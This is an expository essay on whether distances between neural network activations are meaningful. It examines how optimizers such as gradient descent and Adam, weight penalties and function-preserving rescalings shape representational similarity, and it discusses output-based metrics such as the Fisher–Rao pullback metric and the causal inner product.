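Many settings of a ReLU network's weights compute the same function, but training ends at only one of them. If training reliably ended at settings with the same distances between activations, those distances would be more than an accident of one set of weights. In the best-known argument for this view, Kornblith and colleagues hold that a comparison measure should be invariant to rotations of a layer, because gradient descent is, but not to stretches, because they affect gradient descent.

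### How gradient descent uses inner products

Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to how much a small change in that weight would reduce the error. Suppose a hidden layer has readout weights a, and an input with activation h₁ produces an output that is too high by e. A step of size η then changes a by −ηe·h₁. The output for a second input with activation h₂ is a·h₂, so it changes by −ηe(h₁·h₂). Training the readout on one input therefore changes the output for another in proportion to the inner product of their activations.

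Suppose the activations are p = (1, 1), q = (1, 0) and r = (0, 1), with readout (1, 1). A step on p changes the outputs for q and r equally, because both inner products with p are 1. In the stretched version from earlier, which gives the same outputs, the activations are (4, 0.5), (4, 0) and (0, 0.5). The inner products with p are then 16 and 0.25, so a step on p changes the output for q by 64 times as much as the output for r. A rotation keeps all inner products the same, so it wouldn't change how this step affects the outputs.

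This calculation covers only the readout weights. Updates to the earlier weights also change the outputs, and stretching a unit changes their effect in the opposite direction. The two effects don't generally cancel, so the stretched network still learns differently from the original.

Kornblith and colleagues also show that in linear models, gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so the result of stopping training early depends on how the inputs are scaled along each direction. They also show that if the starting weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, rotating a layer's activations throughout training leaves the distribution of training runs unchanged, while an arbitrary linear transformation does not.

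They also found that trained image classifiers with the same architecture but different random starting weights developed similar large principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. Euclidean distances depend mainly on these directions, so the distances were similar too. Some methods for generating images use such distances to make an image's activations in a trained classifier close to those of a target image.

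The structure that training produces also depends on the task. In one experiment in *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation*, only the first two of eight input factors determined the correct class. Before training, those two factors accounted for 22% of the hidden layer's sensitivity to small changes, close to the 25% expected from equal sensitivity to all eight factors. After training, they accounted for 93%.

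This is good evidence that learning depends on inner products and that ordinary training gives repeatable results. But the agreement was partial. The classifiers that Kornblith and colleagues studied had 64 units in their last hidden layer, and in that layer the networks shared a subspace of about ten dimensions, which is also the number of classes. Because the networks differed only in their random starting points, the comparison can't separate the effects of the task from those of the rest of the training setup.

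### Four kinds of solution in a linear network

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, separate the two in a network simple enough to solve exactly. The network computes W₂W₁x with no nonlinear function, so its hidden activation is W₁x. Training minimizes the squared error on a fixed set of inputs and targets. The hidden layer is wide enough that every local minimum of the error is also a global one.

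Many pairs of weight matrices reach this minimum. Braun and colleagues divide them into four families, according to what else they minimize.

| Family | Minimized in addition to the error | Is the similarity matrix unique? |
|---|---|---|
| General solutions | Nothing | No |
| Least-squares solutions | Size of the overall map W₂W₁ | No |
| Smallest-representation solutions | Size of the hidden activations plus size of W₂ | Yes |
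| Smallest-weight solutions | Size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | Yes |

Size here means the sum of the squared entries.

The first two families permit almost any similarity matrix because they constrain only the overall map. W₂ can undo any invertible linear change to the activations. The hidden layer can also carry information about the inputs that the task doesn't need, as long as W₂ maps it to zero. Braun and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which the network learns where each of several items belongs in a tree of categories. They found weights that solve the task perfectly while the activations, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant.

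The other two families put a penalty on each side of the hidden layer, so a stretch that lowers one penalty raises the other. The recommender with separate penalties had unique cosines for the same reason. A small example shows how this fixes the distances, and that the two families can fix different ones.

Suppose the network has two hidden units and must copy four inputs: a = (0, 0), b = (7, 0), c = (0, 4) and d = (24, 0). If W₁ multiplies the first entry by s and W₂ multiplies it by 1/s, the squared weights for that entry add up to s² + 1/s², which is smallest when s = 1. The same holds for the second entry, so in the smallest-weight solution the activations equal the inputs, up to a rotation or reflection. The activation for a is therefore 4 away from the one for c and 7 away from the one for b.

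We now minimize the size of the activations plus the size of W₂. The squared activations on the first unit add up to s²(7² + 24²) = 625s², so that unit contributes 625s² + 1/s², which is smallest when s = 1/5. The second unit contributes 16s² + 1/s², which is smallest when s = 1/2. The activations for b and c become (1.4, 0) and (0, 2), so a's nearest neighbor is now b. Both networks copy every input perfectly, and each has a unique similarity matrix, but the input most similar to a differs between the two matrices.

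In general, the similarities in the smallest-representation solution depend on the targets, while those in the smallest-weight solution also depend on the statistics of the inputs. In the tree task, the smallest-representation solution made items more similar the closer they were in the tree. The smallest-weight solution combined the tree structure with the similarities between the random vectors that represented the items. The two solutions give the same similarities exactly when the inputs are whitened.

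Representational similarity analysis has the same problem. Braun and colleagues moved at random among solutions that compute the same function and compared the solutions' tables of distances. Correlations involving a least-squares solution fluctuated unpredictably. Correlations between a smallest-weight and a smallest-representation solution stayed constant but were below 1, even though both solutions compute the same function.

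### Robustness as a reason for one structure

Developers choose whether to penalize the weights, but a network might also end up with particular similarities because they make it work better. Braun and colleagues tested three possible advantages.

Error on new data depends only on the overall map W₂W₁, which can stay the same while the activations change, so better performance doesn't favor any similarity matrix over another.

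Robustness to input noise also fails to single out one similarity structure, for a similar reason. Noise added to x passes through the whole map, so the expected extra error is proportional to the size of W₂W₁. Minimizing this error selects the least-squares solutions, whose hidden similarities are almost unrestricted.

Noise in the weights is different because it acts on each side of the hidden layer separately. The error from noise in W₂ grows with the size of the hidden activations, and the error from noise in W₁ grows with the size of W₂. With suitably scaled noise, the total error is, up to a constant, the size of the activations plus the size of W₂. The smallest-representation solutions minimize this same sum, so a linear network that is as robust as possible to this noise has a unique similarity matrix.

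In this argument, the similarities depend on the kind of noise. The argument identifies the best solution, but Braun and colleagues leave open which solution training finds. There is no reason to expect an ordinary digital network to be optimal against weight noise unless something in its training rewards robustness to that noise.

They then used a nonlinear network, a two-layer ReLU classifier of handwritten digits with 1,024 hidden units. They altered its weights until the activations for 1,024 training images, displayed together as a picture, looked like two elephants. They required the predicted class of every training image to stay the same.

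This result is weaker evidence than a function-preserving change would give, because the output scores and the predictions for new images could both change. A second experiment addresses most of this weakness. It used only changes that preserve the output for every input, such as rescaling units and adding units with no effect on the output, and also produced a similarity matrix that no longer reflected the digit classes.

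These altered networks performed as well as the originals on new images, as the linear theory predicts. With noise in the weights, however, networks with rescaled, added or duplicated units got worse faster than the originals. Networks with duplicated units did better than those with rescaled or added units because averaging over copies reduces the noise. Raw distances in a compact, trained network may therefore reflect something useful about it, but a network can compute the same function with different distances.

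### Penalties and starting points

Training often includes weight decay, which adds the sum of squared weights to the loss or shrinks the weights at every step. In a ReLU layer, it removes the freedom to rescale units. Suppose a unit's incoming weights have length 4 and its readout weights have length 1, so their squares sum to 17. Multiplying the incoming weights by c and dividing the readout weights by c changes the total to 16c² + 1/c², which is smallest when c = 1/2 and the total is 8.

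We can use this to define a metric for any ReLU network, even one trained without weight decay. We multiply each unit's activation by the square root of the ratio of its readout weight vector's length to its incoming weight vector's length, then measure Euclidean distance. If we double a unit's incoming weights and bias and halve its readout weights, its activation doubles and this factor halves, so the distance stays the same. Computing the metric doesn't require the training data.

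But we could just as well divide the readout length by the length of the unit's list of activations over the data, which corresponds to the smallest-representation penalty. If the squared activations add up to 81 and the readout length is 1, the best scale is 1/3 instead of 1/2. Rescaling also leaves this metric unchanged. The network's weights don't determine which of the two penalties to use, so the metrics fail the uniqueness test unless there is a further reason to prefer one.

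Without weight decay, the final activations can depend on the starting weights. In a linear network with one hidden unit, let w be the incoming weight and a the readout weight, and suppose training ends when aw = 1. If the training steps are very small, w² − a² stays constant. (For linear networks with more units, the corresponding quantity is a matrix, which also stays constant.) A unit that starts at w = a = 0.01 ends at w = a = 1. One that starts at w = 2 and a = 0 ends at about w = 2.06 and a = 0.49. Both compute the same function, but the second unit's activations are about twice as large.

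A network with one unit of each kind would therefore stretch its activations in the second direction only because of its starting weights. Weight decay gradually removes this imbalance. Very small starting weights also make it negligible, which helps explain why Braun and colleagues got a digit classifier whose similarities followed the classes when they trained from small weights.

### Why Adam changes the answer

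Developers usually train transformers with Adam or a close variant rather than plain gradient descent. Adam keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each weight and divides that weight's step by the square root of the average. On the first step, every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by nearly the same amount, however large its gradient is.

When gradient descent updates a linear readout on one input, the output for another input changes in proportion to the inner product of their activations, but this isn't generally true of Adam. Suppose one input has activation (2, 1), and two others have (1, 0) and (0, 1). A gradient descent step on the first input changes the outputs for the other two in the ratio 2 to 1. Adam's first step moves both readout weights equally, so the two outputs change equally.

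Rotating the activations so that the first lies along an axis, at (2.24, 0), moves the other two to (0.89, −0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The inner products don't change, so gradient descent still gives a ratio of 2:1. But Adam now moves only the first readout weight, so its ratio changes from 1:1 to about 2:1. Adam's step depends on the individual coordinates, which a rotation mixes, so the argument that rotations don't affect learning doesn't apply to it.

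The residual stream of trained transformers shows signs of this. A few coordinates can take very large values, even though the layers could use any direction equally well. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took extreme values.

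Kurtosis measures how often a set of numbers contains extreme values. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and so should the coordinates of an activation if its features point in random directions. The model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. Replacing LayerNorm with a normalization that treats all directions alike didn't remove the extreme values, so LayerNorm wasn't responsible.

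Elhage and colleagues then trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. It performed as well as the original. The stream no longer had extreme coordinates, but the vectors the layers computed with still did, in the coordinates in which the model stored its weights. This suggested that Adam was the most likely cause of the extreme coordinates, though they did not test another optimizer.

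Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, ran that test on a 12-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. When they trained the model with Adam, the kurtosis of its activations rose to more than 100 above the bell-curve value. When they used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which treats all directions alike, the kurtosis stayed at the bell-curve value, though training took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The contrast is clear, but it comes from one small model, and kurtosis can miss some kinds of preference for particular coordinates.

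These experiments show that Adam aligns large values with coordinates, which doesn't by itself change any Euclidean distance. They don't show that gradient descent avoids dominant directions, because a single dominant direction spread over all 1,280 coordinates would give a kurtosis near 3 and still raise the cosine between unrelated inputs. The evidence on distances has to come from comparing the solutions that different optimizers reach.

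Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, tested this directly. In one task, nine optimizers each trained a product of two matrices to recover a 40×40 table of numbers from a limited set of measurements. Many tables fit the measurements, but the true one had rank 3, meaning it combined only three patterns. Singh ran each optimizer until it fit the measurements almost exactly.

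The four optimizers that respect rotations, including gradient descent, got closer to the true table than the five that rescale individual coordinates. Adam's error was 0.57 of the size of the true table, compared with 0.20 for a variant that uses one shared scale for all weights and so respects rotations. On larger problems, two of the nine optimizers didn't follow this pattern.

Singh also trained pairs of small transformers to do modular addition. The two models in each pair initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation of the queries and keys in each attention head, so the distances between queries were also the same. With gradient descent, the models stayed as close as two copies that differed only by tiny random noise. With Adam, their outputs diverged at the first step. By the end of training, the products of their query and key matrices, which no such rotation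 can change, differed by 56%.

In Singh's experiments on satellite and aerial images, smaller steps brought Adam's fitted matrix closer to gradient descent's only up to a point. The gap stopped shrinking while it was still hundreds to thousands of times larger than the gap between two gradient descent runs. Singh compared fitted matrices, not distances between activations, so the effect on particular similarities has yet to be measured.

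Even optimizers that respect rotations can learn different solutions. Gradient descent fits the strongest patterns in the data first, while Muon, which also respects rotations, makes weak patterns grow faster relative to strong ones. Muon was better at recovering tables of exactly rank 3, but gradient descent did better once more than about 4% of a table's total squared size lay outside its three main patterns.

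Rotating the weights can also affect performance. In *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024), Adam trained a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters significantly worse after a random rotation of its parameters. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that rotating all the parameters together hurt Adam more than rotating each layer separately. These results are consistent with Elhage and colleagues' finding that rotation did not harm their model, because they rotated activations and left the weights in their original coordinates.

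Designers can also remove a rotation symmetry on purpose. In *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026) added untrained random vectors to the queries and values of each attention head. These vectors give the head a preferred direction, so rotating its weights without also rotating the vectors can change its outputs. In GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters, this substantially improved the performance of some simple optimizers. Whether a rotation affects training therefore depends on design choices as well as on the optimizer.

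### What identical outputs determine

The solutions so far have differed because of the training recipe. Another question is how much two networks must have in common if training brings them to the same outputs. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder et al., 2020) shows that, under certain conditions, their representations differ only by a linear map. This result covers a large family of models that includes language models and many classifiers.

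Let f(x) be the last activation for a text x and g(y) the vector that scores token y. The model turns the scores f(x)·g(y) into probabilities with softmax, so the log of the ratio between the probabilities of y and a fixed token y₀ is f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

Suppose the activations have d entries, and d tokens have linearly independent differences g(y) − g(y₀). Let L be the matrix whose columns are these differences. The entries of Lᵀf(x) are log-ratios that depend only on the model's outputs, so a second model with the same outputs must satisfy Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). Multiplying by the inverse of Lᵀ gives f(x) = Af′(x), where the matrix A = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀ is the same for every text. If the activations also vary in every direction, A is invertible.

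This rules out the curved maps that could change almost any relation between activations. But A can still stretch some directions more than others, so the theorem alone doesn't determine distances or cosines.

This result is stronger if both models end with RMSNorm. Once we move its learned gains into the scoring vectors, every last activation has the same length in both models, so A must preserve the length of every activation that occurs. Each text puts one condition on AᵀA, which has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, or 401,856 when d = 896. With enough varied texts, only a rotation or reflection meets all the conditions. Two such models with exactly the same outputs would therefore have the same cosine between the normalized last activations of any two texts.

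This is the strongest reason so far to think that a network fixes a similarity structure, because it needs no assumption about the optimizer or regularizer. But it covers only the last normalized activation, and it requires the outputs to be identical for every text, which is only approximately true in real training runs.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, show that approximate agreement can be much less informative. They measure the difference between two models' outputs with KL divergence, which is small when the models give similar probabilities to the likely outcomes. They prove that this divergence can be arbitrarily small even when the models' activations are not close to linearly related.

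Their construction rearranges the labels. For example, a classifier could have two-dimensional activations and four labels: cat, dog, car and truck. In the first model, the activations for cats are at (1, 0), dogs at (0, 1), cars at (−1, 0) and trucks at (0, −1). Each label's scoring vector points the same way as its activations and has length 10. The second model is the same except that dogs and cars have swapped places.

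Both models give the correct label a probability of about 0.9999 for every input. But in the first model, the activations for cats are closer to those for dogs than to those for cars, while in the second they are closer to those for cars. No linear map turns one set of activations into the other, because the activations for cats and cars are exact opposites in the first model but not in the second. The outputs differ only in the tiny probabilities of wrong labels. Longer scoring vectors shrink these probabilities and bring the models' outputs even closer together.

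If each input has only one correct label, two classifiers can therefore both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss and still have very different similarity structures. This construction applies less to language models, because most texts have many plausible next tokens. In practice, Nielsen and colleagues found image classifiers with similar performance but substantially different representations. They also define a stricter distance between outputs and prove that models close by that measure have similar representations up to a linear map.

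### What convergence across training runs can show

Despite these possibilities, separately trained networks often resemble one another. Roeder and colleagues found that representations get closer to being linear maps of each other as models and datasets grow. Kornblith and colleagues found that wider image classifiers were more similar to each other, and Nielsen and colleagues found the same for networks on synthetic data. García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Representations*, cite extensive evidence for a stronger pattern, in which the representations of networks with different starting points and training settings differ by little more than a rotation and a uniform rescaling.

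If separately trained networks differed only by rotation and uniform rescaling, all comparisons between Euclidean distances would carry over from one network to another. García-Castellanos and colleagues improved a method for combining parts of separately trained language models by first dividing each unit's activations by their standard deviation. This suggests that the networks also differ in other ways, although the step may have helped for another reason. Syrota and colleagues found a clearer exception when they retrained generative models of gene activity, as the Euclidean distances between cell types varied considerably between training runs.

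Networks may converge because the task requires certain similarities, or because developers use similar architectures, small starting weights, weight decay and optimizers. Retraining with a new random seed can't distinguish these explanations. A better test would vary the weight decay, the optimizer and the scale of the starting weights while keeping the outputs as close as possible, and check whether each input keeps the same neighbors. Singh's experiments vary the optimizer, but they don't report neighbors.

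*The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* compared Adam with an optimizer that penalizes weight changes according to how much they alter the hidden layer's covariance. At matched performance, the second optimizer made the path of the representation through training 29% less tortuous. This shows that the optimizer can affect how a representation forms even when performance is the same, but not that the final distances differ.

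Even if a given training recipe always produced the same distances, an engineer could later rescale a ReLU network's units, changing the distances between its activations but not its outputs. If training is what makes the original distances the right ones, the edited network's true distances are no longer those between its current activations.

The original distances may still help explain why a network has the weights it has. But once training stops, the inner products that shaped its learning no longer affect the network unless its later layers also use them. If training resumes, their role depends on the optimizer. If three inputs have activations (2, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the next step of gradient descent would treat the first input as twice as similar to the second as to the third, while the first step of a newly started Adam on the same network would treat it as equally similar to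 both.

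## Do the network's outputs or its noise fix a distance?

Once training has stopped, a hidden activation matters only through what the later layers do with it. This suggests measuring a change in an activation by how much it changes the output. Function-preserving changes to the network can't alter this measure, because they don't alter the output. We don't have to pick a metric matrix for the hidden layer, but we do need a distance between outputs.

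### A distance between probability distributions

Classifiers and language models output a list of probabilities, one for each class or possible next token. The Fisher–Rao distance between two lists depends on how easily they can be told apart from samples. If a small change alters the probability pₐ of each outcome a by uₐ, the squared length of the change is the sum of uₐ²/pₐ over all outcomes. Raising "yes" from 0.5 to 0.51 and lowering "no" from 0.5 to 0.49 has squared length 0.0001/0.5 + 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0004. Lowering "yes" from 0.99 to 0.98 has squared length 0.0101, about 25 times as much, because it doubles the probability of "no" from 0.01 to 0.02, which is easier to detect from samples.

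Chentsov's theorem gives a reason to prefer this formula. Suppose we split "yes" into "yes, and a coin lands heads" and "yes, and a coin lands tails". The coin adds no information, so a good measure of length shouldn't change. In the first example, the probabilities now go from (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) to (0.255, 0.255, 0.49). The squared Fisher–Rao length is still 0.0004, while the ordinary squared distance falls from 0.0002 to 0.00015. The theorem is that, up to an overall scale, Fisher–Rao is the only way of assigning lengths and angles to small changes that stays the same under every such split.

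Picozzi sketches the proof. When all outcomes are equally likely, they are interchangeable, so the squared length can only be a constant times the sum of the uₐ². Splitting outcomes then extends the rule to unequal probabilities. For example, splitting the second outcome of (1/3, 2/3) in half gives (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so lengths at the two distributions must match. This argument covers every distribution whose probabilities are fractions, and continuity extends it to the rest.

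The theorem applies only to small changes. For larger ones, we can add up the lengths along the shortest path between two distributions p and q, which gives 2 arccos(Σ√(pₐqₐ)). This is 0 for identical distributions and π for distributions with no outcome in common. Some other ways of comparing distant distributions also agree with Fisher–Rao for small changes, so the theorem doesn't determine which one to use.

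### Carrying the distance back to an activation

Suppose the rest of the network turns a hidden activation h into a last activation. The score of each outcome a is the inner product of the last activation with a scoring vector wₐ, plus a constant, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the last activation with respect to h. A small step v in h moves the last activation by Jv and changes the score of outcome a by sₐ = wₐ·Jv.

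Softmax then changes pₐ by pₐ(sₐ − s̄), where s̄ is the average of the score changes, weighted by the probabilities. Putting this into the Fisher–Rao formula gives the sum of pₐ(sₐ − s̄)², which is the variance of the score changes. A step that raises every score equally therefore has length zero, which is correct because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Let H be the covariance matrix of the scoring vectors, with each vector weighted by its probability. The variance is then (Jv)·H(Jv), which equals v·Gv with

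G = JᵀHJ.

This is the pullback metric, so called because it carries a distance on outputs back to the activations.

If we multiply the activations by an invertible matrix A and the later computation undoes the change, J becomes JA⁻¹. G then becomes A⁻ᵀGA⁻¹ and the step v becomes Av, so the factors of A cancel in the squared length. Any metric keeps its lengths if someone transforms it this way, as the stretched map and scale bar showed. But here nobody has to transform G by hand, because an analyst who has only the stretched network can calculate J and H from it and get the transformed G.

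In a simple example, a yes/no output reads h directly with weights (1, 1). At h = (0, 0), both answers have probability 0.5. The scoring vectors are (1, 1) for "yes" and (0, 0) for "no", so every entry of their covariance matrix is 0.25. This matrix is G, because J is the identity when there are no further layers. The step (1, 0) has squared length 0.25. The step (1, −1) has length zero because it doesn't change the sum that the readout computes.

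If we multiply the activations by diag(4, 1/2) and change the readout to (1/4, 2), G becomes the matrix with rows (1/64, 1/8) and (1/8, 1). The step (1, 0) becomes (4, 0), and its squared length under G is still 16/64 = 0.25. The step (1, −1) becomes (4, −0.5), and its squared length under G is still 0.25 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0. The Euclidean squared lengths of the two steps change from 1 to 16 and from 2 to 16.25.

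The same argument applies to smooth invertible maps that bend the space, because G depends only on how the map behaves near each point. It also applies to the spare units described earlier, which can add any amount to a Euclidean distance but nothing to a pullback length.

### Tests on language models

For a small step v, the KL divergence between the network's outputs before and after the step should be about half of v·Gv. In a single-author preprint from September 2026, Picozzi tested this prediction in 11 language models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Across 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, the median ratio of measured to predicted divergence was 1.000, and the ratios ranged from 0.95 to 1.22.

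Calculus guarantees this agreement for small enough steps, so the test shows only that G was calculated accurately and that the steps were small enough. A better test uses a change that isn't chosen to be small. In one layer of Pythia-410M, Picozzi switched off individual features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into simpler components. Across 303 removals, the measured change in output had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the predicted change, compared with 0.896 with how strongly the feature was active.

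Picozzi also changed activations to shift a chosen aspect of the output, such as a model's preference for true statements, and measured the unwanted change in the rest of the output. For the same intended change, steps chosen by Euclidean length caused on average about 12 times as much unwanted change as steps chosen with G when applied a quarter of the way through the network, and about 7 times as much three quarters of the way through. The ratio would be 1 if G were a multiple of the identity, so Euclidean length is a poor guide to the effect on the output in these models. The measured advantage of using G fell from 92% of the predicted advantage for the smallest steps to 76% for the largest.

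A separate experiment compared ten models of different architectures, with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. For 200 sentence beginnings, Picozzi calculated the Fisher–Rao distances between each model's next-token distributions, then checked whether different models ranked the pairs of beginnings by distance in the same order. The average rank correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.62 for cosine distances between activations in the middle layer and 0.61 in the last. Applying the random invertible matrices mentioned earlier lowered the agreement between activations further but did not change the agreement between outputs.

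The 0.88 figure is about distances between outputs and doesn't involve G or any hidden layer. Models that have learned to predict similar text should give similar predictions for similar sentences. Picozzi's experiment with artificial languages supports this reading. When the same kind of network learned two languages with different next-token probabilities, more than 99% of the difference between the languages appeared in its output distances. Changing the kind of network but not the language had almost no effect. The output distances therefore reflect the language more than anything particular to one network. The gap between 0.88 and 0.62 may also be partly due to cosine, which a few dominant dimensions can distort.

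No step of the network calculates G, so it is not obvious that the network uses this metric. The best connection is through training, because for a language model H is also the curvature of the training loss as a function of the last activation, whichever token is correct. But gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, not its curvature, so this connects the metric to the training objective more than to how training changes the weights.

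### Differences that the output does not show

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, point out that the rank of the pullback metric can't exceed the number of possible outcomes minus one. For an image classifier with ten classes, the rank is therefore at most nine. If its hidden layer has 64 units, there are at least 55 independent directions in which the metric gives a small move zero length. Language models have many more tokens than units, so this limit rarely applies to them, but the lengths are still very uneven. On natural text, Picozzi found that five directions accounted for 55% of the output's total sensitivity to the last activation.

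Suppose a classifier only has to tell animals from vehicles. Its hidden layer might still separate poodles widely from beagles, and another readout could use that difference. But if the difference doesn't affect the classifier's output, the pullback distance between them is zero. That distance correctly shows that the difference doesn't matter for this output, but it misses a distinction present in the hidden layer.

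In a language model, the distance also depends on how far ahead we look. Changing the activation at one word can affect the prediction of the next word, or only that of a word two sentences later. A metric that uses only the next word gives the second kind of change zero length. We could use the probabilities of whole continuations instead, but then the analyst has to choose how many words to include.

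Fisher–Rao distance also ignores how similar the outcomes are to each other. If one context makes "sofa" certain, a second makes "couch" certain and a third makes "volcano" certain, any two of the three outputs are 3.14 apart. Picozzi acknowledges that comparing such outputs also requires a distance between tokens, which Fisher–Rao distance doesn't supply. Accurate classifiers have the same problem. In the four-label example from the last section, cats were next to dogs and opposite cars in the first model. Fisher–Rao distance loses nearly all of that similarity structure, since it is 3.11 from a cat to a dog and 3.14 from a cat to a car.

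### A metric that changes from place to place

In the yes/no example, every entry of G is 0.25 at (0, 0). At (4, 0), the probability of "yes" is 0.982 and every entry is 0.0177, about 14 times smaller. The layer therefore has no single metric matrix. To get the distance between two activations that are far apart, we have to add up small lengths along the shortest path between them, and this path may pass through activations that no input produces.

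In a transformer, it isn't clear which lengths to add up. The later layers also use the activations at other positions in the text, so the effect of a change at one position depends on the other words. Picozzi calculates J with the rest of the text held fixed. Two sentences can therefore give different metrics for the same activation, and nothing determines which metric to use on a path from one sentence to the other. Only the last activation avoids this problem, because the next-token probabilities depend only on that activation.

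The results also depend on what we count as the output. Many language models divide all their scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities, and operators often set it below 1 to sharpen those probabilities. G is 14 times larger at (0, 0) than at (4, 0) with a temperature of 1, and about 750 times larger with a temperature of 0.5. If the system always picks the most likely answer, a small change in the activations usually doesn't change its answer. A network that outputs a price or a steering angle doesn't give probabilities, so someone has to assume how its errors are distributed before calculating a Fisher–Rao distance.

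### The added identity matrix

To find the smallest step that produces a given change in the output, we need to invert G. This is impossible if G gives some directions no length, and unstable if it gives them almost none. The usual remedy is to replace G with G + αI, where I is the identity matrix and α is a small positive number, so that every direction has some length. But αI adds α times the step's squared Euclidean length, which can change if we stretch the activation space.

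Let α be 0.1 in the yes/no example. At (0, 0), the steps (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have squared length 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35. The stretch by diag(4, 1/2) turns them into (4, 0) and (0, 0.5). If we recalculate G and add 0.1 times the identity again, their squared lengths are 0.25 + 1.6 = 1.85 and 0.25 + 0.025 = 0.275. One squared length is now almost seven times the other, even though the outputs are the same.

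Picozzi measured this effect in Pythia-410M for 12 prompts, transforming the activations with matrices that stretched some directions up to 100 times as much as others. Transforming the added matrix along with the activations left the calculated step unchanged except for rounding error. Replacing the added matrix with a new identity matrix gave a median error 1.23 times the size of the step. Picozzi concludes that transforming the original identity matrix with the activations is consistent but not canonical, and calls the added matrix a modelling choice. Yao and colleagues describe the same effect in probes, which are readouts that an analyst fits to activations. Penalizing a probe's squared weights makes the result depend on the coordinates, so that only coordinate changes that preserve Euclidean distances leave it unchanged.

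How serious this is depends on the architecture. In the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, the allowed changes are rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling. Rotations and reflections don't change the identity matrix, and rescaling does no harm if α is a fixed fraction of the largest value by which G multiplies any direction, which is how Picozzi sets it. Adding the matrix is therefore consistent in this case, although the size of α still determines how much length to give to directions that hardly affect the output. In a ReLU layer, or among the queries and keys of an attention head, the allowed changes can alter the identity matrix in ways that this choice of α doesn't correct.

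We could also add a different matrix, such as the inverse covariance of the activations or the average of G over many texts. Both transform correctly with the activations, but they depend on which texts we use to calculate them.

### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed another metric based on how a language model scores tokens. They started from the fact that different scoring vectors can give the same probabilities. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that we can subtract a constant vector from all the scoring vectors and multiply the results by an invertible matrix A, as long as we multiply the last activations by A⁻ᵀ. The subtraction changes all the scores by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. Ordinary cosines between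 scoring vectors can therefore differ between models that give the same probabilities.

Park and colleagues looked for an inner product that is zero for any two causally separable concepts, meaning concepts that can vary freely without affecting each other, such as whether a word is English or French and whether it refers to a man or a woman. This condition alone doesn't determine a formula. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes the one they used as a concrete example of a causal inner product. It depends on the covariance matrix Σ of the scoring vectors, with every token in the vocabulary counted equally. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) gives an equivalent method of whitening the scoring vectors with Σ and then taking ordinary inner products.

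For differences between scoring vectors, the metric matrix is Σ⁻¹. The last activations transform in the opposite way, so their matching metric matrix is Σ. The squared length v·Σv of a step v is the variance of the score changes over the vocabulary, with every token weighted equally. The pullback metric at the last activation is also a variance of score changes, but it weights each token by its probability. The two metrics are the same when the model gives every token the same probability, as in the yes/no example at (0, 0), and generally differ elsewhere.

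An example with a vocabulary of four words shows the difference. Let the scoring vectors be (1, 0, 1) for "Paris", (−1, 0, 1) for "London", (0, 1, −1) for "run" and (0, −1, −1) for "walk". The last activation (0, 0, 2) gives each of the two cities a probability of 0.49, and (0, 0, −2) does the same for the two verbs. The table gives the squared lengths of two steps.

| Step | Pullback metric, cities likely | Pullback metric, verbs likely | Causal inner product |
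|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), toward "Paris" and away from "London" | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| (0, 1, 0), toward "run" and away from "walk" | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The causal inner product is the same in every context, so it gives a distance between any two last activations without needing a path. This avoids most of the problems with a metric that varies. But it counts all tokens equally, including word fragments that almost never occur. If designers replaced "Paris" with two interchangeable tokens that share its probability, the lengths in the last column would change from 0.50 and 0.50 to 0.56 and 0.40, while the pullback lengths would stay the same. Chentsov's theorem uses this kind of split to single out Fisher–Rao distance.

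The causal inner product also applies only at the end of the network. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts it with a metric for hidden activations because it belongs to a space of output tokens that doesn't depend on the input. The orthogonality condition that defines it also has weak empirical support. Random concepts are already nearly orthogonal in high-dimensional spaces, and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the orthogonality found by Park and colleagues occurs practically everywhere, even where it should not.

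A later paper by Park, Choe and Veitch with Todd Nief, *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026), argues that no flat geometry, meaning one with the same metric matrix everywhere, can capture the semantic structure of these activations. It proposes a geometry with two kinds of straight line. Suppose we want the point halfway between an output with a 0.5 probability of "yes" and one with 0.982. Averaging the activations gives 0.88, averaging the probabilities gives 0.74, and the midpoint of the Fisher–Rao path is 0.80. All three methods start from the same output probabilities and agree when the two outputs are close together, so the outputs alone don't determine which point is halfway.

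### When the layer itself is noisy

Neurons in a brain respond slightly differently each time an animal sees the same picture. This noise gives another way to define distance. Two stimuli are close if the responses to them overlap so much that an observer of the neurons would often confuse the two.

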